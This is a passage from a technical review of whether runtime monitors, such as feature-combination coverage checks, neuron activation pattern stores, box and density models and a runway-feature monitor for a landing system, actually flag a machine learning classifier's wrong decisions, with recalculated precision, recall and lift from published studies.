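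A simpler explanation is that the groups differ in size. With an accuracy of 89% on about 114 tumours, a classifier gets about 101 right and 13 wrong. Thirteen rows will usually contain fewer different combinations than 101 rows, even if the errors occur at random. The exception fits this explanation because the decision tree was right on 48% of the yeast examples, so its two groups were about the same size. The finding that the difference increases with accuracy fits too. A fair test would compare the errors with equally large random samples of correct decisions.

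Cody and Freeman mainly proposed transforming the features first with *metric learning*, which moves examples of different classes further apart. In 10 of 18 comparisons, at least one transformation gave a larger difference than the original features did. For rice, the original features did better at all three values of t. The differences may reflect group size, so it's hard to interpret a larger one.

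### Which gaps matter

A monitor that treats every missing combination alike will raise many pointless alarms if some features have no effect on the classifier. To find the features that matter, researchers at Virginia Tech built a separate training set for each combination, leaving that combination out. They trained a new model from scratch on each set and tested it on images with and without the missing combination. They kept the training set size and model design constant.

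Lanus and Freeman report that, for a model that detects aircraft in satellite images, image resolution, biome (the type of natural environment) and hour of day affected both the share of detections that were real aircraft and the share of aircraft the model found. Season affected only the share of aircraft found, and camera tilt affected neither. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) gave the significance tests in a talk with the same title as the digits paper, *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. For the share of detections that were real aircraft, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the feature had no effect) was 0.0002 for biome and 0.64 for tilt. In this system, an alarm for an unseen biome would therefore have some basis, but one for an unseen camera angle would probably be uninformative.

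Combinations can also be present in the training data but rare, and a single example may barely change a model. In *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how unevenly combinations occur in training data and how this *skew* affects several standard types of model. In their pilot study on one public dataset, performance sometimes fell and sometimes rose as skew increased. Methods that rank features by importance did not predict which skews would matter, and adding more data did not necessarily fix the problem.

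So a developer can't tell from rarity alone whether to distrust a decision, or even whether performance will rise or fall. The second result is particularly inconvenient because an importance ranking would have been an easy way to decide which combinations to watch.

Researchers have tested characteristic combinations less directly as error signals. Badorf and colleagues investigated how the presence of these combinations in training data and validation data (used to check a model during development) may affect the trained model. They conclude that comparing how often combinations occur shows promise for building datasets, validating models and the feature reduction described earlier. These uses come before deployment and do not flag individual decisions as possible errors.

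### Familiar features in new combinations

Coverage studies use existing data largely unchanged, so an image with a missing combination may also be unusual in other ways. Experiments on *compositional generalization* avoid this problem by training the model on every feature value, such as "cyan" and "cone", but holding back some of the combinations for the test.

*When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020), an influential early study by Madan and colleagues, trained image networks to recognise an object's category and the angle from which it was seen, then tested them on pairings of the two that were missing from the training data. A single network that learned both tasks did better on familiar pairings, but two separate networks did significantly better on new ones. Two systems trained on the same data can therefore have quite different error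 rates on the same missing combinations.

More recent tests cover many more models. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained over 5,000 models on six image datasets labelled with attributes such as size, shape and colour. They varied the size of the smallest combination missing from the training images. Suppose the test image shows a small blue cube. In the easier condition, the training images include small cubes, blue cubes and small blue objects, but no small blue cubes. In the harder condition, even a pair such as "small cube" is missing.

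Almost every model had perfect accuracy on familiar combinations. Accuracy on new combinations was generally lower, and it usually fell further as the missing combination got smaller. When a single attribute value was new, no model generalised properly. This suggests that an alarm should give more weight to a missing pair than to a missing triple.

Accuracy on unseen combinations also varies a lot between models. *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025) compared three models on pictures of a single coloured object, after further training on some of the colour-shape pairs. ViLT, a model that processes images and text together, did well on the pairs it had seen but scored 63.5% and 77.18% on two sets of unseen pairs. For example, it called a cyan cone blue despite having trained on cyan spheres. CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, and a classifier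 built from an image generator both stayed accurate on unseen pairs. An alarm for new colour-shape pairs could therefore help catch ViLT's errors, but it might mostly flag correct answers from the other two models.

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the number of training images and the number of feature combinations separately. Ten colours and ten shapes, for instance, make 100 combinations, but if each colour and each shape appears in only two of them during training, the model sees just 20. Adding more images of the same combinations didn't improve accuracy on the unseen ones, but adding more feature values and more combinations did.

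Uselis and colleagues also proved why some models need so few examples. If a model represents a red square internally as the sum of a "red" part and a "square" part, two combinations per value are enough for it to classify all the others perfectly. Large pretrained models, including CLIP, did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect, which suggests that they only partly have this structure. Even these results favor the models, because the researchers chose the best version of each one by its score on the test itself.

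Real datasets will probably continue to lack some feature combinations. Even in LAION-400M, which contains about 400 million captioned images, Uselis and colleagues found that plausible combinations such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" are rare or absent. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) notes that accuracy still drops on unseen combinations despite larger scale. A monitor that flagged every new adjective-noun pairing would therefore raise many alarms, many of them for images that a good model classifies correctly.

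The training data can reveal only so much about a missing combination. Suppose a model predicts how far two drugs lower blood pressure. In the training data, drug A alone lowers it by 10 points and drug B alone by 5, and no patient takes both. The model adds the two and predicts a drop of 15. If the drugs act independently, the prediction is right. If they interact and the true drop is 40, the prediction is off by 25 points. The training data and the model are the same in both cases.

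*Stable but Hidden* (2026) gives a general form of this argument. Let the true answer be g(x) + λh(x), where h is an interaction that is zero for every combination in the training data and λ is its strength. The fitted model f can't depend on λ. Write D(λ) for its average squared error on the missing combinations, and E for an average over them. Expanding the square gives

D(λ) − D(0) = aλ + bλ², with a = 2E[(g − f)h] and b = E[h²].

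Since b is positive, a strong enough interaction always increases the error. A weak one can reduce it if a is negative, because the interaction then offsets a mistake the model was already making. In the paper's experiments, a was positive, and the error rose across the range of strengths tested while the model and its training data stayed the same.

When a combination is missing, the model's answer therefore depends on an assumption about how the features combine. To check this assumption, a developer needs examples of the combination itself or knowledge of the subject, such as pharmacology in the case of the two drugs.

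### Learning the warning signs from past errors

If labelled examples are available, there is a more direct method than looking for gaps: find the combinations that accompany a model's mistakes. Cito and colleagues built a tool for this, Machine Learning Model Diagnosis (MMD). Eberlein, Cito and Grunske (2025), in *Efficient Understanding of Machine Learning Model Mispredictions*, present a faster successor, MMDFast. It works in three steps:

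1. Run the model on labelled data and mark each decision as right or wrong.
2. Train a second model to predict the wrong ones, and keep the three features that help it most.
3. Fit small decision trees to those features and turn their branches into rules, adding rules until they cover enough of the errors (60% by default).

By default, each branch contains at most two conditions. *Assessing the Degree of Feature Interactions that Determine a Model Prediction* (Khadka, Shree and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for this limit. On three datasets, a subset of the features was enough to determine most of a model's predictions.

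One of Eberlein and colleagues' tasks is to predict *merge conflicts*, which occur when programmers make incompatible changes to the same code. For Python projects, the tool learned to flag the prediction as untrustworthy if programmers had changed files in parallel and made more than one commit (a saved set of changes), or if they had added more than 23 lines. Here the tool flags a prediction because a combination is present, and that combination need not be unusual.

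Eberlein and colleagues tested both tools on held-out data from eleven datasets, with a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) as the model under diagnosis. The results for four of them, as medians over repeated runs, show the range:

| Task | MMD precision | MMD recall | MMDFast precision | MMDFast recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts, Python | 16.9% | 47.6% | 34.4% | 62.4% |
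| Merge conflicts, PHP | 13.6% | 62.7% | 32.6% | 66.4% |
| Hotel bookings | 19.5% | 87.7% | 20.3% | 85.0% |
| Heart failure | 46.5% | 80.0% | 57.7% | 65.2% |

MMDFast had a significantly better balance of precision and recall on ten of the eleven datasets. It was also much faster, taking under two seconds on the Python data, while MMD took more than half an hour.

Eberlein and colleagues put the accuracy of sophisticated models on the Python data at about 95%. With a 5% error rate, MMDFast's rules would have a lift of about 7 and flag roughly 9% of decisions, catching over three-fifths of the mistakes. About two in three flagged decisions would be correct. The hotel result is weaker. If the model is wrong about 20% of the time, a precision of 20.3% is no better than picking bookings at random. One of the hotel rules covers every booking made between about 8 and 228 days ahead, and a rule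 that broad catches many errors because it flags many bookings.

Such rules have helped engineers fix models as well as flag decisions. At Facebook, MMD showed that long crash reports from Apple devices were a major source of errors in a model called Bug2Commit. Engineers added features to handle these reports, and the errors decreased.

The method needs enough labelled examples that the model got wrong. It can't reliably assess a combination that has never occurred in the labelled data, and a rule may stop working when the inputs or the model change. A coverage alarm can flag a combination the first time it appears, but it gives no evidence that the model gets that combination wrong. A developer could reasonably use both, provided the coverage alarm is restricted to features that have been shown to matter.

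### When the expected pattern is there for the wrong reason

Neither kind of gap appears if a classifier relies on a familiar pattern that has nothing to do with the object. Lanus and colleagues give the well-known example of a classifier meant to distinguish huskies from wolves. Its training data lacked huskies in snow, and it learned to detect snow, so it labels a husky in snow as a wolf.

When the true label is known, the problem is easy to find, because "husky, snow" is missing from the training data. During operation, a monitor has only the classifier's answer, so it would look up "wolf, snow", find plenty of examples and raise no alarm. Snow might even count as a characteristic feature of wolves in that dataset. The coverage check is therefore much better at finding this fault in a dataset before training than at catching the resulting errors afterwards.

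Image networks can also rely on patterns that people wouldn't recognise as features. *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models* (2021), an article from MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science, describes research by Carter, Jain, Mueller and Gifford on what they call *overinterpretation*. They covered more and more of an image until they reached the smallest piece that still produced a confident decision from the network.

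Networks trained on CIFAR-10 remained confident when 95% of the image was removed and the remaining fragments meant nothing to a person. Other networks could classify an image with over 90% confidence mainly from its borders. One network used backgrounds, edges or particular patterns of sky to recognize traffic lights and street signs.

These fragments lacked almost every feature that a person would consider characteristic of the object, but they contained all the features that the network used. Its answers weren't necessarily wrong, because the borders and patches of sky do go with certain classes in these datasets. They do so in the test images as well as the training images, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the problem. Such a decision can be inside the model scope and still depend on a pattern that will fail when the scenery changes.

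According to the MIT article, developers could use the same covering procedure to validate a model before deployment. If the smallest piece of an image that a driving system classifies as a stop sign shows only a tree branch, the car may stop where there is no sign.

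## Are decisions with unfamiliar or missing internal features more often wrong?

Coverage checks need someone to name the features first, and the test on rotated digits even used the true labels. A neural network computes its own features for every input, labelled or not, so a monitor can read them while the system runs, when there is no right answer to compare with. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists four indirect ways to detect errors in systems that interpret camera images: comparing the output with another sensor, with domain knowledge such as the laws of motion, or with earlier frames, and examining how the network reached its decision. Examining the decision works only if errors are detectable in the internal features, which may be unfamiliar or may lack something that correct decisions usually have.

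### Storing the patterns of correct decisions

The 2018 monitor of Cheng and colleagues checks for unfamiliar features by looking up each input's on/off neuron pattern in the store for the class that the network chose. It treats an "on" neuron as the presence of a high-level feature and an "off" neuron as its absence. The designer enlarges each store to include near matches, up to a chosen maximum *Hamming distance*, γ (gamma). The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of neurons on which they differ.

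Write pat(x) for the pattern of input x, H for the Hamming distance and Z_c^γ for the enlarged store of class c. Then

Z_c^0 = { pat(x) : x is a training input of class c that the network assigns to c }

Z_c^γ = Z_c^(γ−1) together with every pattern p for which H(p, p′) = 1 for some p′ in Z_c^(γ−1).

Suppose the monitor watches three neurons, and every correctly classified training image of a car turned only the third one on. The store for "car" then contains the single pattern 001, and γ determines which of the eight possible patterns pass:

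| γ | Accepted for "car" | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 001 | the other seven |
| 1 | 001, 101, 011, 000 | 100, 010, 110, 111 |
| 2 | all except 110 | 110 |
| 3 | all eight | none |

With γ = 0, the monitor flags every pattern it has not stored, and with γ = 3 it can never flag anything. Real layers are larger, but the set of accepted patterns still grows quickly with γ. In a layer of 40 neurons, each stored pattern adds 40 neighbours at distance 1 and another 780 at distance 2.

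Cheng and colleagues keep the stores in binary decision diagrams, a compact format in which the time to look up a pattern grows at most in proportion to the number of neurons. The format becomes impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so for wider layers they monitor only the neurons that most affect the score of the class in question.

This monitor's design means it can miss two kinds of error. It records whether a neuron is on but not how strongly, so it treats values of 0.01 and 2.1 as the same. It also looks up patterns by the network's predicted class, so it doesn't flag a scooter misclassified as a car if the scooter's pattern matches that of a real car.

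### How often the alarms were right

Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and reported the share of images that raised an alarm and the share of these flagged images that the network got wrong. They didn't report how many errors the monitor caught, but this can be calculated from their figures if the test used MNIST's usual 10,000 test images. An error rate of 1.19% then means 119 errors. The last four columns below are calculated this way.

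| γ | Images with an alarm | Alarm precision | Errors caught | Alarm recall | Lift | Error rate without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 82 of 119 | 69% | 9 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 44 of 119 | 37% | 18 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 19 of 119 | 16% | 27 | 1.0% |

As γ increases, an alarm is more likely to mark an error, but the monitor misses more errors. At γ = 2, the setting Cheng and colleagues highlight, the monitor raises no alarm on 99.4% of images, and nearly a third of its alarms mark actual errors. But it misses 100 of the 119 errors, so discarding every decision with an alarm would reduce the error rate of the remaining decisions only from 1.19% to 1.0%. At γ = 0, doing so would reduce the rate to 0.4% but would also discard 684 correct answers.

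Subtracting each row from the one above shows how the error rate changes with the distance to the nearest stored pattern:

| Distance to the nearest stored pattern | Images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact match) | 9,234 | 37 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 565 | 38 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 141 | 25 | 17.7% |
| 3 or more | 60 | 19 | 31.7% |

The error rate rises at every step, which is good evidence that unfamiliar patterns and errors occur together. A yes-or-no alarm discards some of that information. A monitor that reported the distance would let the operator treat a near match differently from a pattern unlike any in the store.

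Cheng and colleagues also tested a network that distinguishes 43 kinds of German traffic sign. Here they built the monitor for stop signs only, and it watched a quarter of the 84 neurons in the layer. At γ = 3, it raised an alarm on 4.58% of images, and 54.54% of those were wrong. An alarm that is right more often than not sounds impressive, but it rests on very few images. The smallest number of images that fits all of the reported percentages is 240:

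| γ | Images with an alarm | Alarms (derived) | Errors among them (derived) | Alarm precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 79 | 8 | 10.13% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 36 | 7 | 19.44% |
| 2 | 7.08% | 17 | 7 | 41.17% |
| 3 | 4.58% | 11 | 6 | 54.54% |

Six of the 11 alarms were for wrong decisions, which is compatible with a true precision of about 23% to 83% (95% confidence interval). The lift is also uncertain, because the published error rate of 3.27% is for all 43 kinds of sign. If the 240 images contained only the eight errors in the first row, the lift at γ = 3 would be about 16 and the recall 75%. Any further errors would lower both.

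The error rate doesn't rise as steadily here. A third of all the images had patterns that were new to the monitor, but the network got only one wrong among the 62 images at a distance of 1 or 2 from the nearest stored pattern. A slightly unfamiliar stop sign was apparently unlikely to be misclassified.

Both sets of results may also be somewhat optimistic, because the method chooses γ using validation images and the reported precision comes from validation images too. The method increases γ until an alarm is likely to mean an error. Cheng and colleagues note that the precision will carry over to operation only if the inputs keep coming from the same source.

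They stress that every alarm is correct in one sense, because the pattern that raised it is missing from the store. They consider this an advantage in safety certification, where a statistical claim about future inputs is harder to defend. But a missing pattern doesn't guarantee a wrong decision. At γ = 0, all 766 alarms on digits came from patterns missing from the store, yet 684 of those digits had been read correctly.

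The overall alarm rate can also be useful. If a monitor that normally flags 0.6% of images starts flagging 3%, the inputs have probably changed, and the developers may need to update the network. They can draw this conclusion without knowing whether any particular alarm was right.

### Silencing alarms on small changes

Accepting every pattern within a fixed distance of a stored one is a crude way to reduce false alarms, because it ignores which neurons are likely to change. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes false alarms on a laboratory race track, where slight changes in lighting during the day set off a monitor. Using validation images to enlarge the store of patterns didn't solve the problem.

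Cheng's solution is to calculate in advance, for each training image, bounds on the value of each monitored neuron if each pixel, or each value at a chosen earlier layer, changes by up to Δ (delta). Suppose the bounds for three neurons are −0.9 to −0.4, −0.2 to 0.3 and 1.5 to 2.4. The first neuron will stay off and the third will stay on, but the second could be on or off, so the monitor stores both 001 and 011. A monitor with γ = 1 would also accept 101 and 000, which no change of this size can produce.

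The monitor provably never raises an alarm for an input within Δ of a training image. On the track, the share of false alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, and the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice about as often as before. Some other versions raised no false alarms, but they raised hardly any correct ones either.

These figures concern unfamiliar scenes. Cheng didn't measure whether the network, which plotted waypoints for the vehicle, performed worse when the monitor raised an alarm. The guarantee also means that the monitor can't flag a wrong answer caused by a tiny adversarial change within Δ, at least in the version described, which keeps one store for all outputs.

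Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe several other monitors, which record the range of each neuron's values instead of on/off patterns. One raises an alarm only when more than a set number of neurons leave their range. They also describe a 2023 system that compares patterns in parallel on graphics processors instead of using decision diagrams, which makes it practical to monitor the convolutional layers of image networks. Its developers tested it on OOD detection. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan think the field still lacks a rigorous method for designing and validating such monitors.

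Choosing a layer is a problem for all of them. According to the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), combining several layers often helps, mainly because the designer no longer has to find the best one. One tool in the survey, Dissector, checks whether a network's layers point to the same decision.

### Storing the patterns of wrong decisions too

A familiar pattern can be typical of mistakes, and an unfamiliar one isn't necessarily dangerous. In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021), Wu, Falcone and Bensalem therefore store the features of both right and wrong decisions. They sort the features into clusters and enclose each cluster in a *box*, which records each neuron's lowest and highest values in that cluster.

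Their worked example has two neurons. Among the training inputs that a small network assigned to class 1, four were right and two were wrong:

| Inputs assigned to class 1 | Neuron values | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Right, first cluster | (0.078, 0.062), (0.222, 0.162) | 0.078–0.222 by 0.062–0.162 |
| Right, second cluster | (0.69, 0.61), (0.79, 0.71) | 0.69–0.79 by 0.61–0.71 |
| Wrong | (0.289, 0.281), (0.389, 0.381) | 0.289–0.389 by 0.281–0.381 |

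The monitor accepts a new input that falls only in a box of right decisions, returns "uncertain" for one that falls in boxes of both kinds, and rejects everything else. It accepts (0.14, 0.13), which is in the first box, and rejects (0.58, 0.56), which is in none of them.

Without clustering, a single box around all four right decisions would stretch from 0.078 to 0.79 and from 0.062 to 0.71, and the box of wrong decisions would lie entirely inside it. The monitor would accept (0.58, 0.56) and label an input at (0.3, 0.3) uncertain, even though that input looks just like the earlier mistakes. Wu and colleagues use the number of "uncertain" answers as a diagnostic. If there are many, either the boxes are too large or the network doesn't separate right decisions from wrong ones.

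The tests can't show how well the monitor catches ordinary errors. The test data combined 10,000 digits with 10,000 pictures of clothing, which a digit network can never label correctly. The network was 99.24% accurate on digits, so it misread about 76 of them. Clothing therefore made up more than 99% of the decisions the monitors were supposed to reject, and a monitor could have scored very well without catching any misread digits.

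The network's high accuracy also leaves few wrong decisions to store and learn from. It classified 99.76% of the 60,000 training images correctly, so it made about 144 mistakes, or about 14 for each of the ten classes.

Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) faced the same shortage with *Prophecy*, a tool developed partly at NASA. It fits a decision tree to a layer's activations and turns the branches into rules. This is similar to searching tables of data for error-prone feature combinations, except that the features are neurons. One rule for mistakes on handwritten digits has seven conditions on neuron values, and the network misclassified every training image that met them. On new images, the rule had a precision of 80% and a recall of 30%. Digit networks usually misread only a percent or two of their inputs, so 80% is probably many times the network's overall error rate.

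The tool did much worse on CLIP, which was sorting pictures into cars and trucks. CLIP was right on 98.12% of 5,173 pictures. To have a reasonable proportion of errors to learn from, Gopinath and colleagues used all 97 mistakes but only 400 of the correct decisions. Their percentages fit a test on 149 pictures, 49 of them misclassified, which gives these counts:

| Rule for | Test pictures that met the rule | Decisions of that kind among them | Precision | Share of that kind in the whole test |
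|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 11 | 4 | 36.4% | 32.9% |
| Right decisions | 103 | 69 | 67.0% | 67.1% |

Neither rule did noticeably better than picking pictures at random. The first has a lift of 1.1, so in the full collection, where fewer than 2% of decisions are wrong, its precision would be about 2%. Gopinath and colleagues write that the rules show potential, but these numbers don't support that claim for error detection.

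Chance is a likely explanation. The layer has 263,168 values per picture, and the tool had about 348 training pictures, 48 of which were mistakes. With so many values to choose from, some set of conditions will almost inevitably single out a few of the mistakes, just as the tortoise had combinations that no other animal shared.

Using a short list of concepts that people can name can reduce the number of candidates. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) describes a monitor that uses such a list. For each class, the monitor builds one heatmap of the concepts present in right decisions and another for wrong decisions, then compares a new input's heatmap with both.

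### How common are the features?

Yes-or-no stores treat a pattern that occurred once in training like one that occurred a thousand times. A density model assigns each set of features a probability density, so it can also recognise features that are merely rare. Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, used a *Gaussian mixture*, which describes the training features as a number of overlapping bell-shaped clusters:

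p(F) = π₁ N(F; μ₁, Σ₁) + ... + π_K N(F; μ_K, Σ_K)

Here F is the list of features the network computed for an image, N is the bell-shaped (normal) distribution, and each cluster k has a centre μ_k, a spread Σ_k and a weight π_k. A decision counts as suspect if p(F) is below a threshold chosen on validation images. The model covers the features of all training images together and doesn't use their classes or distinguish right from wrong decisions.

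On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, the network's features for test images tended to be less probable when its decision was wrong than when it was right. In a statistical test, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was about 2 × 10⁻¹³. For comparison, Shao and colleagues fitted a much more elaborate model, PixelCNN, directly to the pixels, but it couldn't reliably detect mistakes. An image that the network gets wrong apparently needn't be unusual itself, even if the features computed from it are.

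The pixel model also shows why a small p-value is not enough to justify an alarm. Its p-value was about 9 × 10⁻⁵, but the distributions for right and wrong decisions were almost indistinguishable. With thousands of test images, even a tiny average difference between the two is statistically significant.

For a Wide ResNet with 80.22% accuracy, the feature model detected mistakes about as well as the network's own confidence scores, which the researchers had adjusted to match actual accuracy. For a DenseNet with 72.76% accuracy, the adjusted scores did better. The feature model's main advantage was on out-of-distribution images, where it beat the adjusted scores in most tests.

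Another experiment by Shao and colleagues bears on whether unusual features cause the mistakes. They moved each test image's features slightly towards more probable values and had the network classify the result. If unusual features were the main cause of errors, this should have corrected many of them. It corrected some but introduced others. The DenseNet's accuracy rose from 72.74% to at most 73.39%, and the Wide ResNet's hardly changed. The test isn't conclusive, since the nearest probable features may belong to the wrong class, but it suggests that unusual features can signal an error without being easy to correct.

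### When an expected feature is missing

Hamming distance treats a missing feature and an extra one the same. In the three-neuron example, 000 lacks the feature that all the cars had, and 011 has it along with another, but both are at distance 1. Testing whether *missing* features signal errors requires a method that counts them separately from extra ones.

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) describes Barlow, which predicts the errors of a standard image network, ResNet-50, from the strength of features in a second network. It fits a small decision tree for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The second network was trained to withstand small adversarial changes, because people find the features of such networks easier to recognise.

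One of the features responds to dog collars. When ResNet-50 answers "Rhodesian Ridgeback", a breed of hound, it is wrong 20.93% of the time. When the collar feature is weak or absent, it is wrong 31.84% of the time, and these cases contain 45.61% of the errors. The other figures below follow from those three:

| Answer "Rhodesian Ridgeback" | Share of such answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Collar feature weak or absent | 30% | 31.8% |
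| Collar feature present | 70% | 16.3% |

The collar is missing from 46% of the wrong answers and 26% of the right ones, which gives a lift of about 1.5. If a missing collar triggered an alarm, roughly two in three alarms would still be for dogs that the network had identified correctly. A collar doesn't determine a dog's breed, but the feature helps because the network associates ridgebacks with collars, or because the two tend to appear together in the photographs.

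Purses show a similar effect. The network gets 30.85% of all purse photographs wrong, and 41.79% of those without a visible buckle. Engineers can use this comparison to find what the network misses, but a monitor can't use it in operation, because the comparison starts from photographs known to show purses and the monitor would have to start from the network's answer "purse".

Singla and colleagues counted the classes in which a split on one feature isolated a group with an error rate at least 10 percentage points above average and more than a fifth of the errors. They found such a split in 59.6% of classes when they grouped inputs by true class, but in only 21.1% when they grouped them by the network's answer. Using trees with up to three successive splits raised the second figure to 64.9%. Some of these splits flag the presence of a feature and others its absence.

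Even 21.1% may be too high for a monitor on new images, because the trees were built and scored on the same photographs, which ResNet-50 had also trained on. Singla and colleagues say they aim to guide engineers, not to predict individual failures. The figure for single splits rose from 21.1% to 78.7% when they analysed a network that, like the one that supplied the features, was trained to withstand adversarial changes. A monitor may therefore do better with features that the classifier itself uses, although adversarially trained networks also tend to make more mistakes, which leaves more for the trees to detect.

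### A landing system that checks for runway features

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of missing features to an aircraft landing system, using the network's own features. The network is trained to find the four corners of a runway in an image taken during the approach, so that software can work out the aircraft's position from them. Because the system must work from several kilometres away, an error of more than two pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres.

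The network is a *vision transformer*, which divides the image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches and computes a list of 384 numbers for each one. To locate a corner, it gives every patch a weight and takes the weighted average of the patches' positions. Single numbers in the list rarely have a clear meaning. Valentin and colleagues therefore assume that each meaningful feature corresponds to a direction, that is, to a particular mixture of all 384 numbers. They searched for 512 such directions, which they call *atoms*, so that every patch's list z is approximately a sum of a few of them:

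z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + ... + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂, with at most eight of the x's different from zero.

Here d₁ to d₅₁₂ are the atoms, and each x is the strength of one atom in that patch. The search alternates between choosing the best eight atoms for each patch and adjusting the atoms to fit the patches better. The resulting sums reproduced over 90% of the variation in the original lists.

#### Content and style

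The researchers wanted the monitor to rely on the runway itself and ignore incidental appearance, such as the colours of a particular flight simulator. Their images come from the X-Plane simulator, Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS and Bing Maps, which all show runways on approach but in different visual styles. An atom that is active about equally often in images from all four sources probably responds to something they share.

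For each atom, Valentin and colleagues calculated how often it is active in each of the four sources and divided the standard deviation of these rates by their mean. Rates of 4%, 5%, 5% and 6% give a ratio of about 0.14, and rates of 16%, 2%, 1% and 1% give about 1.27. They labelled atoms with a ratio below the median *content* and the others *style*. The patches that most strongly activate content atoms show runway markings, tarmac edges and the horizon, while those for style atoms show rendering artefacts and ground textures.

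The median split labels half the atoms as content, whatever they respond to, and could misclassify some of them. Valentin and colleagues point out that if all four sources had clear skies, an atom for clear sky would count as content.

They estimate that content atoms account for 81.7% of the network output's total reliance on atoms. The figure was nearly as high, at 79.8%, for a version of the network trained from scratch, although that version was much less accurate, with a median error of 3.2 pixels on test images compared with 1.9 for the main version. The researchers conclude that reliance on content can't explain the difference in performance. A high figure is therefore not evidence that a particular prediction is accurate.

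#### The alarm

The monitor combines the patch lists of an image into a single summary, giving most weight to the patches that determined the corners, and checks which atoms are active in it. It then calculates a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(b + β₁a₁ + ... + β₅₁₂a₅₁₂)

Each a is 1 if the atom is active and 0 if it isn't, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The researchers required b to be zero or negative and every β to be zero or positive. An active atom can therefore only raise the score, and the monitor gives an image a high score only if enough of the right features are active. For example, if b = −3 and three atoms each have β = 2, the score is 5% with none active, 27% with one, 73% with two and 95% with all three.

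The fitting procedure penalises large values of β, which sets most of them to zero. At the setting Valentin and colleagues use as an illustration, 34 atoms remained, 78% of them content atoms. No single combination of them is necessary. An image's summary can have at most eight active atoms, so every image, including the best ones, lacks at least 26 of the 34. In this respect, the monitor resembles checking whether an image has *any* of a class's characteristic combinations.

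When the monitor rejects an image, an engineer can see which features were missing. This is an advantage over the density model, where a low density shows only that the features were unusual.

#### What the score of 0.96 measures

Valentin and colleagues call an image *out-of-model-scope* if the network's representation of it lacks the features that the network relies on. To test the monitor, they cut two kinds of window from the same images. One kind contained the whole runway, with a margin. The other left all four runway corners outside the frame, so no network could have located them. They trained the monitor on 70% of the windows and tested it on the rest.

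The monitor reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.96, which means that a randomly chosen window with a runway got a higher score than a randomly chosen window without one 96% of the time. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. The researchers write that the 34 atoms are enough to detect "if the input contains a runway or not".

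The test favoured the monitor in two ways. The monitor had trained on the same artificial kind of runway-free window that it later had to recognise, and the researchers had fitted the atoms to features from the test images. The monitor might do worse on fog, a dirty lens or a road that resembles a runway.

The share of alarms that are right also depends on how many windows lack a runway, which AUROC doesn't take into account. Suppose a threshold catches 90% of the windows without a runway and wrongly flags 10% of those with one, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.96 allows. If one window in 100 lacked a runway, only about 8% of the alarms would be right.

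More importantly, Valentin and colleagues never compared the monitor's score with the error of the predicted corners. Their "model scope" therefore differs from that of Guérin and colleagues, who count an input as in scope if the model's answer is correct. The two definitions can give different results, because the network might find plenty of runway features and still place a corner 20 pixels off, or locate all four corners accurately when few of the 34 atoms are active.

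The first kind of disagreement could be common. The network's median error on runway images was 1.9 pixels, so if a prediction had to be within two pixels to count as correct, somewhat under half of the runway images would be outside the model's scope as Guérin and colleagues define it. A minority of difficult images, in which something hid the runway or part of it was out of frame, raised the mean error to 4.4 pixels. A monitor should reject the predictions on these images. But the AUROC test counted every window with a runway as in scope, no matter how bad the prediction, so rejecting one of these images would have lowered the monitor's score.

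The study also doesn't test the monitor on the kind of image the researchers designed it to catch, one that looks valid but in which the network fails to find the features it needs. A window without a runway is easy to recognise as invalid, and a check of the input alone might catch it.

Testing whether the monitor's score predicts errors would take little extra work. About 14,000 of the held-out windows contain a runway, and the researchers know the true position of its corners. They could sort these windows by score and check whether pixel error increases as the score falls.

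## Does detecting out-of-distribution inputs catch wrong decisions?

Many of the monitors that read a network's internal features come from research on OOD detection. Researchers in that field usually test a monitor by mixing ordinary test images with images from another source and measuring how well it separates the two. The test does not measure whether the network classified the images correctly, so a good result shows that the monitor recognises unfamiliar inputs, but not how many wrong decisions it would catch.

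### How detectors measure unfamiliarity

One approach is to measure how far an input's features are from those of the training examples. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take the features f(x) that a network computes just before its output layer. They calculate the average features μ_c of each class c in the training data and score a new input by its distance from the nearest average:

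M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

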